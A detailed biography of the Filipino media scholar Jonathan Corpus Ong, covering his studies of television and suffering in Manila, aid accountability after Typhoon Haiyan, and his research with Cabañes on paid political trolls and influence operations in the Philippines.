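# Jonathan Corpus Ong: A Professional Biography

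## Education and the study of television audiences in the Philippines

Jonathan Corpus Ong is a Filipino media scholar, professor of global digital media at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and founding director of its Global Technology for Social Justice Lab. He is best known for a 2018 study, written with Jason Vincent Cabañes, of the people who run fake accounts in Philippine politics. Before that he spent years studying how people respond to other people's suffering on television.

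According to the Center for Art and Thought's short contributor profile, *Dr. Jonathan Corpus Ong*, Ong was born in Manila in 1981, completed his doctorate at Cambridge in 2011, taught at Hong Kong Baptist University and joined the University of Leicester in England in July 2013. He was an associate professor at UMass Amherst by 2019, when PIDS, a Philippine government research institute, profiled him for a conference. UMass Amherst's *Jonathan Corpus Ong* lists a research fellowship at Harvard from 2020 to 2023 and an Andrew Carnegie Fellowship from 2022 to 2024.

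Ong works mainly by media ethnography (also called media anthropology), which studies media by interviewing and observing the people who use or make them over a long period. He later used this method to study disinformation, which is false information that people share knowingly and to cause harm, unlike misinformation, which they share without that intent. In recent work he prefers the term "Global Majority", which overlaps with "Global South", for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and their diasporas. On his staff page at UMass Amherst, he writes that he puts the voices of ordinary citizens and insecure workers at the centre when he judges whether media practices are good or bad. Working out what is good from what people think is not simple, and this difficulty goes back to his earliest research.

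### Training and first studies

Ong took a BA in communication at Ateneo de Manila and an MSc in politics and communication at the London School of Economics. He began his career in advertising and media. He was planning to teach communication at the time and thought he needed to immerse himself in the culture that drives it, according to The Philippine STAR's *The truth about upholding “truth” in the disinformation age*. Gates Cambridge's *Jonathan Ong* records that he entered Cambridge in 2007 as a Gates scholar at Corpus Christi College. He took his PhD in sociology at Cambridge.

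Media scholars were then debating, mostly on the basis of footage, what journalists owe to the victims of war and disaster whom they film. For *Children Watching Children*, Ong (2008) studied fifteen Filipino children aged nine to twelve, viewers whom researchers had seldom approached. Eight were middle-class and seven working-class, and the two classes met in separate focus groups in December 2006. Each child drew the problems of children in two parts of the world. The children then watched clips from American and British news channels about children made homeless by Hurricane Katrina, Iraqi children who could not play outdoors because of the war, and an orphan in Darfur.

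The middle-class children said a lot about faraway places, much of it stereotyped. They drew Africans in clothes made of leaves and an Arab child under a guillotine for stealing food. The working-class children knew much less about foreigners and imagined them with troubles familiar from home, so the American children they described had lost their parents in a house fire or sat through a typhoon. Several called the Iraqi children lucky because their parents were still alive. Ong interpreted these answers using "proper distance", the media theorist Roger Silverstone's idea that we should see other people as both like us and unlike us. The middle-class children tended to see sufferers as too different from themselves, and the working-class children tended to see them as too similar. Two small groups can't show that class causes this difference, and Ong did not claim that they could. Neither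 group seemed numb to bad news. The children wanted to help but had picked up from adults the idea that nothing could be done.

He was also studying Filipinos in London. His *Watching the Nation, Singing the Nation* (2009) examined how migrants there constructed their identities through news and karaoke. He worked on a second project with Cabañes, then at the University of Leeds. For *Engaged, but not immersed* (2011), they interviewed and observed ten Filipino scholars in London between December 2006 and March 2007, and conducted further interviews in 2009 and 2010. They studied the students' "public connection", their basic orientation towards a world of shared public issues, and which country it was directed towards.

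The students' attention was on the Philippines. One, who had no television and no money for a licence, proudly demonstrated how to find pirated Philippine newscasts on YouTube. Another, asked about British politics, replied that he didn't give a damn. Most expected to return to the Philippines and spoke of this as a duty, though good careers were also waiting for them and some had felt snubbed in Britain. But they avoided one another. When a student with political ambitions approached a senator's daughter at a human rights event, she asked his surname and told him she had never heard of it. After encounters like this, the students stayed away from the meetings and read and argued about Philippine politics online.

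Ong and Cabañes concluded that the students often used media to maintain the class divisions of Philippine society. Some of their interviews complicate this a little, because a few students said they sometimes preferred the company of Filipino domestic workers, with whom they had less need to assert their status. They feared rivals of roughly their own rank instead.

### The Poverty of Television

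Ong's doctoral research became his first book, *The Poverty of Television* (Ong, 2015), which Anthem Press published while he was at Leicester. The book draws on twenty months of ethnography in Metro Manila between 2009 and 2011. Ong wanted to know when viewers are moved by images of suffering and when they turn away, how their circumstances shape their response, and what poor people make of television's stories about them. He recorded life stories and ran focus groups with upper-, middle- and lower-class residents, watched television with people in their homes, volunteered at media organisations and interviewed people in the industry.

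The existing literature was about "distant suffering". Scholars typically considered a Western viewer, safe at home, and asked the moral question of whether pictures of a catastrophe in another country would make that viewer care. Ong thought this approach did not fit Manila well, because someone there watching a report on poverty may well be poor. He wrote in the book's *Conclusions* that suffering in the Philippines is "in here" and that no resident of the city can honestly claim ignorance of it.

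His alternative is based on "mediation", which he uses in the chapter *Theorizing Mediated Suffering*, following Silverstone, to mean the circulation of meaning among the people who make a programme, watch it and appear in it. Each part of this process raises its own moral questions. Ong uses "textual ethics" for those about how a programme depicts a sufferer, "audience ethics" for those about how viewers respond, and "ecological ethics" for those about the direct dealings between media organisations and the public.

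Suppose a critic judges a programme only by its text, a recording in which a poor woman weeps and a host hands her cash. The critic may conclude that the show degrades her and that viewers will learn to pity people like her or stop feeling anything, without having met her or the viewers. The recording also leaves out some of what matters morally, such as the hours she spent in a queue outside the studio. But Ong didn't think collecting viewers' reactions was enough either. In *“Witnessing” or “Mediating” Distant Suffering?*, Ong (2014) faulted text-centred studies for overemphasising the power of news stories to wear out compassion, and audience studies for listing responses with too little about the programmes and social conditions behind them.

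Off-screen dealings between television networks and viewers matter a great deal in the Philippines, because the networks provide some services that a weak state does not. In the chapter *Audience Ethics*, Ong reports that poor viewers go to them for health care and legal advice as well as entertainment. In some areas, media institutions lend money to viewers on condition that they stay loyal to the network. The anthropologist Mangahas (2016) found this lending surprising in *Television of, by, and for the Poor?*, a review from the University of the Philippines.

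Viewing habits differed sharply by class. Rich viewers had largely stopped watching local television, which they found depressing and exploitative, and watched cable and foreign programmes instead. They avoided poor districts in much the same way. Poor viewers watched local television, where they saw lives like their own and hoped for practical help. Some also told Ong that they had little else to do, because they were short of work and going out cost money. The middle classes fell in between and had less time to watch. Ong argues that these habits express moral judgements as well as tastes. He treats *jologs*, a derogatory term for the noisy and tacky taste of the poor, as a word of hatred.

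The noontime show *Wowowee* made the disagreement public. It mixed game show, talk show and reality television, and its producers often chose contestants for their misfortune, such as a disability or abandonment in childhood. The host drew out a tearful life story and sometimes gave the contestant cash before the game began. The harshest criticism came from the upper class, which had mostly stopped watching local television. They called this "poverty porn" and saw the contestants as victims whom the network shamed for profit. Poorer viewers asked whether the story was true and whether the person deserved the money more than others did. Many of them valued the chance to be seen. In *Spectacular Suffering on Philippine Television*, a conference paper from his time in Hong Kong, Ong (2012) had already reported that low-income viewers welcomed the recognition that academic critics and middle-class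 viewers considered exploitation.

### An evening with the news

*Security and Anxiety in News Consumption*, the chapter on news posted by Anthem Press, includes a scene from Ong's fieldwork. One Monday in early June 2009, he went to watch the newscast *TV Patrol* with Amparo, a woman approaching forty who lived in a neighbourhood of narrow alleys. He got lost and arrived late, and she hurried him in so that he wouldn't miss the latest news. One report that evening was about state schools turning children away because their classrooms already held ninety pupils each. Along with interviews with officials, it showed mothers in tears and, for a few seconds, a five-year-old boy sobbing in a corner because he had nowhere to sit.

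Amparo turned to Ong, blinking as if to hold back tears. The boy had reminded her of her own childhood. She had not gone past fifth grade and had promised herself that her daughter would do better. When Ong tried to console her, she told him that watching the news gave her inner strength. She mentioned a passenger boat that had capsized the week before, killing several children. Stories like that made her see how lucky she was to have her family complete and food to eat.

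Ong found little "compassion fatigue" among his poorer viewers, even though Philippine newscasts show death and disaster every night. Critics of disaster coverage often warn of this fatigue, in which people see so much misery that they avoid it or stop being moved by it. The repetition didn't bore these viewers, because they took each report as another instalment in a long story of endurance that included them. Their sympathy had limits, though. Elsa, a 42-year-old laundrywoman, saw a report on a fire in a middle-class subdivision and thought there must have been graver events to cover.

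The news strengthens Amparo's resolve about her daughter and makes her feel sorrow for the boy in the corner. Her evening is good evidence against the idea that such reports leave poor viewers numb or helpless, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they lead anyone to help. Morse (2015) points out in a review, *Jonathan Corpus Ong, The Poverty of Television*, that viewers of every class found reasons to do nothing about the suffering they saw. Ong had begun with an interest in cosmopolitanism, the idea of moral obligations to people beyond one's own community, and ended up doubtful that television could foster it. The rich looked away, and the poor felt too deprived to take responsibility for others. Still, the networks' charities drew most of their funds from coin banks, which the rich seldom came across, and Ong describes the result as a loop of mutual aid among the poor.

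### What reviewers praised and doubted

Academic readers received the book well. It won the Philippine Social Science Council's research award for social scientists under forty. In an endorsement for the publisher, Lilie Chouliaraki of the London School of Economics called it the first ethnography of mediated suffering in the global South. Her analyses of news texts were among the work Ong wanted to test against real audiences. In the two full reviews, Morse thought the findings should make scholars who analyse texts more careful about their own position, since they widen the range of meanings a programme can have, and Mangahas saw a contribution to Philippine anthropology. If rich and poor people in one city judge the same show so differently, Mangahas reasoned, sweeping statements about "Filipino morality" are hard to defend.

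She thought the book had few anecdotal field notes for an ethnography, and she would have liked the interviews verbatim as well as in English translation. She found the analysis brilliant but the book repetitive to the point of tedium in places. The shortage of field notes is the more serious fault, because scenes like the one in Amparo's house let readers check Ong's interpretation against what happened better than short interview quotations do. Morse suggested that Philippine networks had become so involved in people's welfare that Ong should have considered "mediatization", the theory that social life comes to follow the logic of the media.

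Ong calls viewers' judgements of right and wrong in the media "lay moralities", and he wants scholars to check their ethical ideals against them. The hardest problem, which he raises himself in his concluding chapter, is whose lay moralities are correct when they conflict. More interviews could not settle this. That poor viewers welcomed *Wowowee* does not make it right for a network to pay people for their tears. They may have welcomed it because nobody else was offering money, and Ong cites the sociologist Randy David's old complaint that television neglects the causes of poverty. Fieldwork can, however, show that a moral argument rests on a false premise. A critic who condemns the show because its audience must feel degraded, or because viewers must be growing numb, has made a factual claim, and Ong's evidence counts against it.

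Ong needed a standard of his own to go further. According to Mangahas, he demanded that media encourage compassion across classes and offered guiding questions for applying that standard. He seems unlikely to have drawn it from the viewers he studied, because their sympathies so rarely crossed class lines. He relied on his own judgement again in a postscript, where he feared that social media was influencing Philippine television to begin dropping poverty from view. Viewers who hated "poverty porn" might have been relieved, but Ong saw the "soothing, eerie silence" as a new crisis of representation.

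## Leicester, Typhoon Haiyan and the turn to disinformation

Ong became a lecturer in media and communications at the University of Leicester in July 2013, while his first book was still in preparation. On 8 November that year, Typhoon Haiyan struck the central Philippines. According to Goldsmiths' Humanitarian Technologies project, the typhoon caused more than 6,300 casualties and displaced or otherwise affected over 12 million people.

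After Typhoon Haiyan, aid agencies handed out rice and building materials and also set up text-message hotlines. Many people in the field hoped that mobile phones and social media would let survivors say what they needed and hold the agencies to account, though there was little evidence either way. Ong, who had previously researched television audiences, worked on two studies of whether survivors could make themselves heard by the agencies.

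### Two studies of survivors

Mirca Madianou of Goldsmiths, University of London, led the first, the Humanitarian Technologies Project. Ong was a co-investigator, and Britain's Economic and Social Research Council funded the work. Between April 2014 and January 2015 the team interviewed and observed 102 survivors in two areas of the Visayas, the central island group, and followed their activity online. They also interviewed 38 experts from aid organisations, local civil society, government, telephone companies and software developers. They wanted to know whether the technology gave survivors a "voice", which Madianou, Longboan and Ong (2015) defined as the ability to give an account of oneself and take part in social processes.

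Madianou, Ong and colleagues (2015) reported in *Humanitarian Technologies* that only nine of the 102 had used an agency's feedback platform, and most of those nine received only an acknowledgement or a clarification. The researchers also read several agencies' databases and found that many of the messages were thank-you notes. Aid agencies' radio stations invited feedback by text, but listeners mainly used the service to request songs and dedicate them to friends and relatives. The team thought this did people good after a disaster, though it did nothing to redistribute aid. Middle-class survivors were more successful at using the technology to draw attention to their problems. The poorest often lacked both the equipment and the skills, so the researchers warned that the new tools could widen inequality and create a "second-order disaster".

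Ong led the second study himself, with funding from the UK's Department for International Development. It was part of a joint project by Plan International, World Vision and the International Organization for Migration, which were running their own aid programmes after the typhoon. The fieldwork, reported in *Obliged to be grateful* (Ong, Flores and Combinido, 2015), lasted from December 2014 to February 2015. The team heard from 221 people in 22 villages, many of them in 33 focus groups, and deliberately included people who had received no aid. The villages were in Tacloban, the city with the most deaths, and in Roxas City, Estancia and Bantayan Island.

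The researchers introduced themselves as academics and played down their link with the agencies so that people would speak more freely. They still relied on those agencies to find some of the hotline users, and often received a list of names with no explanation of how they had been chosen. The agencies would presumably have favoured satisfied users, so this weakness can hardly explain the critical findings.

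### Why gratitude can silence complaint

The title *Obliged to be grateful* refers to *utang na loob*, a debt of gratitude. Filipinos owe it to people who have helped them, especially those who have done more than family or neighbours normally would. Foreign aid workers have no duty to help, so the debt to them is large. Anyone who criticises them risks being called *walang hiya*, without shame, which is one of the most damaging things one Filipino can say of another. People complained more readily about their own government because they felt entitled to demand help from it. This contrast is the best evidence for Ong's argument, since the same people had grievances against both the government and aid workers.

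People also kept silent out of prudence, whether or not they felt grateful. Poor Filipinos often depend on a patron, such as a local politician, who hands out goods and expects loyalty in return. Many treated the agencies as patrons too, and feared that they would lose their place on the aid list if they complained. Others did not know that the hotlines existed or what they were for. In all 22 villages that Ong's team visited, people first thanked the agencies and then criticised them, so they had plenty of opinions about how agencies should behave. Madianou and colleagues' explanation for the low use of the platforms, that accountability is a Western concept with little hold in the Philippines, therefore seems too strong.

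They preferred to say it in person. A man in Tacloban said that, face to face, an aid worker could tell whether he deserved help or was faking it "with artificial tears". A woman there said she could watch the worker's reaction and adjust her argument, which she couldn't do by text. Where agencies placed staff in a village, people also used the hotlines more, because they trusted the staff and the staff had assured them that criticism would not lead to exclusion. *Utang na loob* persisted in these villages, so it can't have made criticism impossible.

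Much of the criticism concerned who received aid. Agencies had limited funds and tried to direct them to the worst-off, using criteria such as damage to a house or a family's livelihood. On Bantayan, they gave most of their livelihood support to fishing families. Pedicab drivers, who earned about $2.25 a day, received none, and some of them complained. One agency told Ong's team that it considered fishing more "sustainable" than transport work, and that the drivers had no organisation it could work with. Ong and colleagues found that agencies used feedback to correct lists of recipients or change how they distributed goods, but found no case where feedback led to a new programme for a group the agencies had left out.

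Ong's team argued that selective aid fitted badly with *kapwa*, the Filipino idea of a self shared with others. Neighbours count as extended family, so people feel shame as well as envy when one house gets a new roof and the next does not. Some people used the hotlines to report neighbours whom they thought undeserving. Those who were removed from an agency's list as a result would try to find out who had reported them. Two village leaders refused aid because there was not enough for everyone. By contrast, people in Tacloban thought it fair when the Tzu Chi Foundation, a Buddhist charity, gave every family $270 to $400 in cash, depending on its size.

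These cases show that selective aid did harm that the agencies' surveys were likely to miss. Equal shares might not have been better, though, since spreading the same money across a village leaves less for families with no house. Culture may also explain less than the team supposed, because people without a concept of *kapwa* can resent a neighbour's new roof too. The team acknowledged that researchers in other countries had seen selective aid divide communities, sometimes violently.

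### Digital sweatshops

The people who collected complaints for aid agencies also had grievances. In an October 2016 article for *The Guardian*, Ong described one he called Joel, who had managed Facebook pages for American clients for $5 to $7 an hour. The typhoon cut off his town's electricity for a month and its internet for three months. When he got back online, he found that clients unaware of what had happened had filled his page with bad reviews. He took a temporary contract with an aid agency and ran its hotline, which received appeals for food and shelter day and night. He passed the appeals to his superiors with a list of proposed solutions, which they filed away.

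Another worker, Michael, had to build a digital map of survivors' feedback. His project had six months to spend its money, but the software was fully working for only two of them, and the agency never handed it over to the local government. He thought a spreadsheet would have been enough. Both men believed that such projects served donors more than survivors. *The appearance of accountability* (Madianou, Ong and colleagues, 2016) reached the same conclusion about the feedback itself, which agencies passed to donors as evidence of "impact" and did not return to the communities.

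Ong placed these jobs among what he called "digital sweatshops", virtual assembly lines of people doing repetitive tasks on short contracts. The term fits the contracts better than the tasks, since Joel's work was emotionally demanding and he complained mainly that nobody used his ideas. But the article connected two subjects that researchers usually kept apart, humanitarian technology and the cheap online labour for which the Philippines was already known.

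The Newton Tech4Dev Network, which Ong founded with money from the British Council's Newton Fund, covered both subjects. According to the network's *About the Network*, it linked Leicester with De La Salle University in the Philippines, and Ong led it with Peter Lunt and Julio Teehankee. Members studied media in disasters, community life after a crisis, and the working conditions of freelancers, content moderators and paid trolls. The network's *Research Projects* describes research on freelancers that used life-story interviews and workplace visits to examine both what attracted people to the work and its risks.

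The network held its first workshop in November 2016. Bartholomew (2017) reported in *Newton Tech4Dev Network Launch* that Ong and Combinido said there that local aid workers could "get the same use-and-discard treatment as the software they're using". Cabañes, by then also at Leicester, spoke on a panel about digital sweatshops that followed.

Ong was still at Leicester at the time of the workshop and had joined UMass Amherst by the following academic year. *Department of Communication* (2017), part of the university's 2017–18 guide, lists him as an assistant professor, but the previous year's faculty list, *Communication*, does not include him. He may not have moved there directly from Leicester, because a biography from City, University of London also mentions an undated post at Tulane University in the United States.

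### How the disinformation research began

Ong has given three accounts of how he came to study disinformation, the earliest in his 2018 study with Cabañes. Days before the American election of November 2016, BuzzFeed reported that students in the Macedonian town of Veles were running false news sites aimed at Donald Trump's supporters, apparently for money. Ong and Cabañes also read about a teenager in Singapore who had done small political jobs for the Trump campaign through an online work platform. Members of the network were already investigating digital sweatshops, and they wondered whether Filipinos were doing similar work for politicians at home or abroad. After research from December 2016 to December 2017, Ong and Cabañes reported that they had found an organised local industry working for Philippine politicians, but no evidence of outsourced political sweatshops.

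Ong gave another explanation on the podcast Reimagining the Internet, shortly before the Philippine election of May 2022. In the episode *Jonathan Corpus Ong on Digital Labor in the Phillipines*, he told Ethan Zuckerman, a colleague at UMass Amherst, that he had tried to interview content moderators, who remove violent and hateful posts from social media. Outsourcing firms employ many of them in the Philippines, where the government has promoted digital work as an alternative to leaving family for a job overseas. But the moderators had signed non-disclosure agreements and were very hard to reach, so the project turned to other hidden kinds of digital work. Ong found it paradoxical that the people removing hate speech were so close to those whom politicians paid to produce it. A UMass Amherst profile of him also attributes the change of direction to the non-disclosure agreements.

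Later that May, after Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had won the presidency, Ong spoke to Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press in an interview published in *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2022). Ong began with Rodrigo Duterte's election as president in 2016. He said he had wanted to interview people who worked on national and local campaigns, from the strategist down to the influencers and the person who copies and pastes messages into community groups. He did not mention an earlier plan that had failed. He had told CNN Philippines much the same in April, according to Good News Pilipinas' *Filipino professor Jonathan Ong named Carnegie Fellow for Philippine troll disinformation research*. He said then that the problem "started in 2016" and that he wanted to know who worked in troll operations and how they had been recruited.

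The three accounts are compatible, and in all of them the events of 2016 matter and Ong begins with the workers rather than the posts they wrote or the voters who read them. Duterte's victory made political campaigning on social media an urgent subject, the news from Macedonia suggested that it might be a form of outsourced labour, and the moderators' silence gave Ong a practical reason to look for other people to interview. The two setbacks he describes differ in that he knew content moderators existed but could not get them to talk, whereas he looked for Filipinos doing outsourced political work and did not find them. In 2018, he and Cabañes mentioned moderators only as a group they had considered comparing with the trolls.

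The 2018 account is probably the best guide to the order of events, because Ong and Cabañes wrote it soon after the fieldwork and had little reason to invent a failed search. The version Ong gave Hendrix omits the false start but accurately describes how the interviews proceeded. Ong had once worked in advertising, and the researchers first approached managers they knew in the industry who had taken part in the 2016 campaigns. Those managers then introduced them to more junior staff.

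This route was unlikely to lead the team to the people it had first set out to find, freelancers doing political work for foreign clients through online platforms. People who ran campaigns for Philippine politicians could introduce Ong to their own subordinates, but they had no particular reason to know these freelancers. Such work may have existed without the team finding it.

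## The 2018 study of paid trolls with Jason Cabañes

Ong's contacts in advertising led him to people who designed online campaigns for politicians alongside their usual work for consumer brands. He studied them with Jason Vincent Cabañes, his co-author on the research about Filipino students in London. Cabañes was a lecturer in international communication at Leeds when their report appeared in 2018, and an associate professor at De La Salle University in Manila by 2019. He had written about race in Manila's entertainment media and, with Jayeel Cornelio, about the rise of trolls in the Philippines.

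Ong and Cabañes led the project and released the report, *Architects of Networked Disinformation*, at a conference at Ateneo de Manila University. In UMass Amherst's announcement, Ong said they wanted to expose the system that had made trolling a profession, not to shame individual workers. In the University of Leeds' *Fake news production and social media 'trolls'*, Cabañes stressed that financial insecurity and career ambitions had drawn many of the lower-ranking workers into the work.

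### Twenty interviews

Between December 2016 and December 2017, Ong and Cabañes interviewed twenty people for 90 to 120 minutes each. Six were advertising and public relations strategists. Five were anonymous influencers, who ran humorous or inspirational accounts with at least 50,000 followers and sometimes slipped in paid messages. The other nine were fake account operators, who used invented profiles to repeat and applaud the influencers' posts.

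Strategists often boasted, and Ong and Cabañes suspected them of wanting credit from professors with foreign degrees as well as from their peers. The junior workers were warier, and a few seemed never to have told anyone about the job. The researchers promised anonymity and avoided the word "troll" until the interviewee used it.

They also observed more than twenty Facebook groups, pages and Twitter accounts, some for Duterte and some against him, and a few interviewees gave them the passwords to fake accounts. This let them check some of what interviewees told them. Aisa, a 29-year-old strategist, said her firm had never used fake news to promote a candidate for mayor and had relied on "supplemental accounts". These turned out to be Facebook pages that promoted the candidate while posing as independent local news.

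The approach comes from production studies, which examines media by starting with the tasks, pay, identities and reasons of the workers who make them. Earlier researchers had studied the casting staff of confrontational talk shows and the cameramen of soft-core pornography. In *When Disinformation Studies Meets Production Studies* (2019), a journal article based on the same fieldwork, Ong and Cabañes argued that scholars of disinformation had examined its messages and technology closely but had said little about who produced it or how those people justified their work.

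### What the term covers

Ong and Cabañes define networked disinformation as the organised production of political deception by diverse, loosely connected groups of digital workers, who divide responsibilities within a hierarchy. The workers take short contracts, usually on top of another job. They seldom share an office and often don't know how their part fits into the client's plan.

This differs from state propaganda, in which a government gives the orders and pays the workers. Ong and Cabañes compared their interviewees with China's "fifty-cent army" of paid commentators. According to the political scientist Rongbin Han, readers easily recognise the army's posts because rigid instructions make them sound unnatural. The Filipino workers served clients from across the political spectrum, and the influencers wrote in their own style. The strategists also distrusted bots (accounts run by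 software), which one compared to the white walkers in *Game of Thrones*, "stupid and obvious and easily killed".

Paid workers are harder to distinguish from real supporters. Georgina, an influencer who managed others, said that hired influencers who admired the candidate wrote 30 to 50 posts a day, while the rest wrote five. Some who disliked a client passed the job to a colleague who was a fan. A paid post can therefore express a sincere opinion. The campaigns also depended on unpaid supporters to spread their messages, and much of the anger in those supporters' comments was real.

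"Influence operation" is a better term than "disinformation" for much of what the twenty people did. Ong and Cabañes followed Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan in reserving "disinformation" for false information. But people can make a slogan look popular, or praise a mayor under an invented name, without saying anything false except about who is speaking and how many people agree. Later researchers mostly prefer "influence operation", which means a coordinated and concealed effort to shape opinion, whether or not its content is false.

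### From the client to the reposted message

Ong and Cabañes disguised the campaigns they learned about, so nobody can follow any named campaign from start to finish, but their interviews show how a typical hashtag campaign worked.

A campaign began with a politician who wanted to improve their image, protect themselves from a scandal or damage a rival. Many clients took little interest in the methods. Rachel, a 28-year-old strategist, said that corporate clients scrutinized everything she presented, whereas a veteran politician running for president left the campaign objectives to her. Strategists also made it easy for clients not to ask about the methods. Grace, 44, listed fake account operators in her budgets as "digital support workers". She won one client by telling him to go online at six in the evening and watch her team make a hashtag trend worldwide.

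The strategist wrote the message and hired the influencers. Georgina, a 28-year-old transgender woman with a degree in computer engineering, ran six anonymous accounts and would bring in about ten other influencers. Each influencer rewrote the message to suit an account's established character, which might be sweet or foul-mouthed. They earned more when their posts drew more reactions, and the best performers could win the latest iPhone or a meeting with a celebrity. Fake account operators then shared and praised the posts to make the campaign look popular. Followers passed on the hashtag without knowing that it was paid for, and the strategist hoped that journalists would report it as public opinion.

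Paying for reactions made the results hard to control. One team produced a racist meme mocking a politician's dark skin, and it went viral. The strategist had planned an attack on him but complained that her influencers had "gone too far". Ong and Cabañes thought she was less troubled by the racism than by the risk of making her client's rival a victim. They use the term "volatile virality" for giving up control in exchange for reach.

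They had a less complete view of another campaign, which supported the burial of the dictator Ferdinand Marcos in the Heroes' Cemetery in November 2016. They watched it online, where some posts called for healing and unity and others attacked opponents of the burial. One post calling Vice President Leni Robredo insane drew more than 7,200 comments, some wishing death on her and her three daughters. In the 2018 report, they say that this activity closely resembled a networked disinformation campaign. Ong made a stronger claim in Carnegie Council's *Fake News in the Philippines, with Jonathan Corpus Ong* (2018), where he said they had been able to map the influencers and fake accounts pushing the story. The report's more cautious claim is better supported, because Marcos loyalists could have posted much of the same material without being paid.

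### Who is to blame

Ong told Carnegie Council that he and Cabañes called one of their questions the "How do you sleep at night?" question. Nobody they interviewed accepted the label of troll, and workers at every level said that someone else produced the real fake news. Gloria, a 48-year-old strategist, was proud of a series of documentary-style videos about a prominent political family, which she said contained "truths, but slightly fudged".

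Grace had developed her Twitter techniques while promoting a telecom brand and celebrity events. She took on more political work in 2016 because she wanted a change from the challenges of her usual corporate accounts. She likened herself to Olenna Tyrell, a character in *Game of Thrones* who secretly arranges the murder of a king.

Risa was a new graduate working in the office of a candidate for mayor in Metro Manila, and she hoped the job would earn her references for law school. The chief of staff, who ran two fake accounts herself, made the junior staff create their own for no extra pay. Complying showed *utang na loob*, the same sense of debt that had kept typhoon survivors from criticising aid agencies. Some of Risa's colleagues attracted 500 friends with profile pictures of women in bikinis, while her account had only twenty. Ong and Cabañes suspected she had sabotaged it, though she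 never said so and may simply have put little effort into it. She resigned three months before the election.

Grace is much more to blame than Risa. Grace had a successful career, chose her clients and decided how the work would be done, whereas Risa obeyed an employer whose good opinion she needed and then left. Georgina is a harder case. Employers had repeatedly turned her down for engineering jobs, she thought because of how she looked, and she was supporting her family and saving for her transition. This explains why she entered the trade, but it is a weaker excuse for recruiting others into it or for her hope of becoming a strategist.

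In 2018 Ong and Cabañes put most of the blame on the strategists. In their 2019 article, they also blamed the politicians who hire them. The addition matters because Risa took her orders from a politician's chief of staff, and her story involved no advertising strategist. The strategist who complained about the racist meme also shares responsibility for it if she was paying her influencers according to how far their posts spread.

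Ong had taken television viewers' moral judgements seriously. He recorded the workers' judgements just as patiently but treated most of them as excuses. This is reasonable, because the strategists profited from the conduct they were judging, while the viewers were judging programmes that other people had made.

### What twenty interviews can show

The researchers found the six strategists through their own contacts, and the strategists chose which subordinates to introduce. Because the study started with advertising managers, it was likely to find them in charge, and it can't show what share of Philippine political deception the advertising industry runs. It does show that people in that industry run some of it, for several political camps and in broadly similar ways. Ong and Cabañes had good grounds to object when other researchers named Duterte's party as the only Philippine player.

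Readers also can't tell how many people provided the most striking evidence. The 2018 report attributes a remark about how briefly one plays an invented character to an influencer called Michael, while the 2019 article attributes it to Georgina. The change may be deliberate, to disguise the speaker. But the sample included only five influencers, so it matters whether a remark came from one of them or two.

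Ong and Cabañes argued that understanding the workers did not mean absolving them, and that naming a few villains would leave the trade intact. Reporters had already unmasked some troll operators, who were then harassed online. This adequately answers the worry that listening with empathy lets wrongdoers off, but anonymity also protected the strategists and politicians. Ong and Cabañes pointed out that news organisations have struggled to hold the strategists to account because they depend on advertising money, yet the researchers' own promise of confidentiality prevented them from naming either group. They acknowledged this as a trade-off. The other trade-offs they acknowledged were giving up the clear story of heroes and villains that journalists could tell against Duterte, and favouring local rules on how campaigns operate over pressing platforms to remove content.

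Ong and Cabañes did not measure whether the trolling changed votes. They studied who did the work and why, and in their 2018 report they warned against assuming that voters are gullible. Ong has sometimes been less careful. He told Carnegie Council he guessed that competition between Duterte's online teams was why the campaign had been so effective, and in a later book chapter, *The Political Trolling Industry in Duterte's Philippines*, he called Duterte's investment in social media "efficient". The interviews can't establish either claim, because strategists measured success by trends and shares and had good reason to tell clients and researchers that these won elections. But the abuse directed at people like Robredo is harmful whether or not it changed votes.

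### Four work models, and a comparison with Indonesia

Ong and Cabañes distinguished more clearly between Grace's work and Risa's in *Politics and Profit in the Fake News Factory* (2019), written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia. They added research on the May 2019 midterm elections and sorted political trolling into four "work models", according to how far politics or profit drives each. In the in-house model, a politician's chief of staff makes employees run fake accounts. In the advertising and PR model, a politician or donor hires a strategist like Grace. In the clickbait model, a business earns advertising money when people visit its pages. In the state-sponsored model, the government pays for attacks on its critics.

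Twinmark Media Enterprises, their example of clickbait, ran 220 Facebook pages until Facebook banned it shortly before the 2019 campaign. According to former employees and an investigation by the broadcaster ABS-CBN, Twinmark paid celebrities to share its stories, including Mocha Uson, a pro-Duterte influencer who became a government official. Many people had suspected instead that Uson or the government had hired the company. Twinmark began with entertainment news, moved to praising Duterte because those stories drew more clicks, and only later sold its services to politicians. It may have earned as much as 400 million pesos, about €7 million, over four years, while its writers received around 13,000 pesos a month.

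This is some of the best evidence that researchers should study the business behind the posts, because anyone who had read only Twinmark's pages would have taken them for propaganda. Ong and Cabañes had less evidence for the state-sponsored model, which they took from reports by Philippine news organisations without interviewing anyone who worked in it. Their research therefore provides little basis for comparing the size of the state's operation with that of the commercial ones.

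The Philippine press covered the NATO centre's publication. In *Philippines' 'fake news' farms thrive due to politicians, industry players* (2019), a news story on philstar.com, Ong said that the typical troll was a "savvy entrepreneur" looking for political and corporate clients, not a sad man in his parents' basement. That description fits Grace or Georgina, but the typical troll may have been closer to Risa, since Ong and Cabañes reported that the in-house model was the most common arrangement they had seen and that its workers were often junior employees who got nothing extra for the work.

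Ong and Ross Tapsell, a researcher on Southeast Asian media, then compared the 2019 elections in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand in a report for NATO StratCom COE in Latvia. They found that a wider range of politicians were hiring digital specialists, and that deception had become more entrenched despite new laws and educational campaigns. Indonesians call the paid workers "buzzers", Filipinos call them "trolls", and Thais call them "IOs", short for information operations. In a 2022 article, Ong and Tapsell applied the idea of work models to Indonesia and the Philippines. According to *Influence Operations as Brokerage* (Gaw, Agonos and colleagues, 2025), by then they considered the advertising and PR model dominant during elections. This need not contradict the earlier finding about in-house staff, who also work for politicians between elections.

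### Later interviews with insiders

Gaw and her colleagues call the work of Ong and Cabañes foundational, and their own study comes closest to testing it. They interviewed 27 people about paid covert work in the 2022 elections, when Marcos's son won the presidency, and kept the 22 whose paid involvement they could confirm. Six field researchers found the interviewees through contacts in government, marketing and outsourcing, a wider set of starting points than Ong and Cabañes had used.

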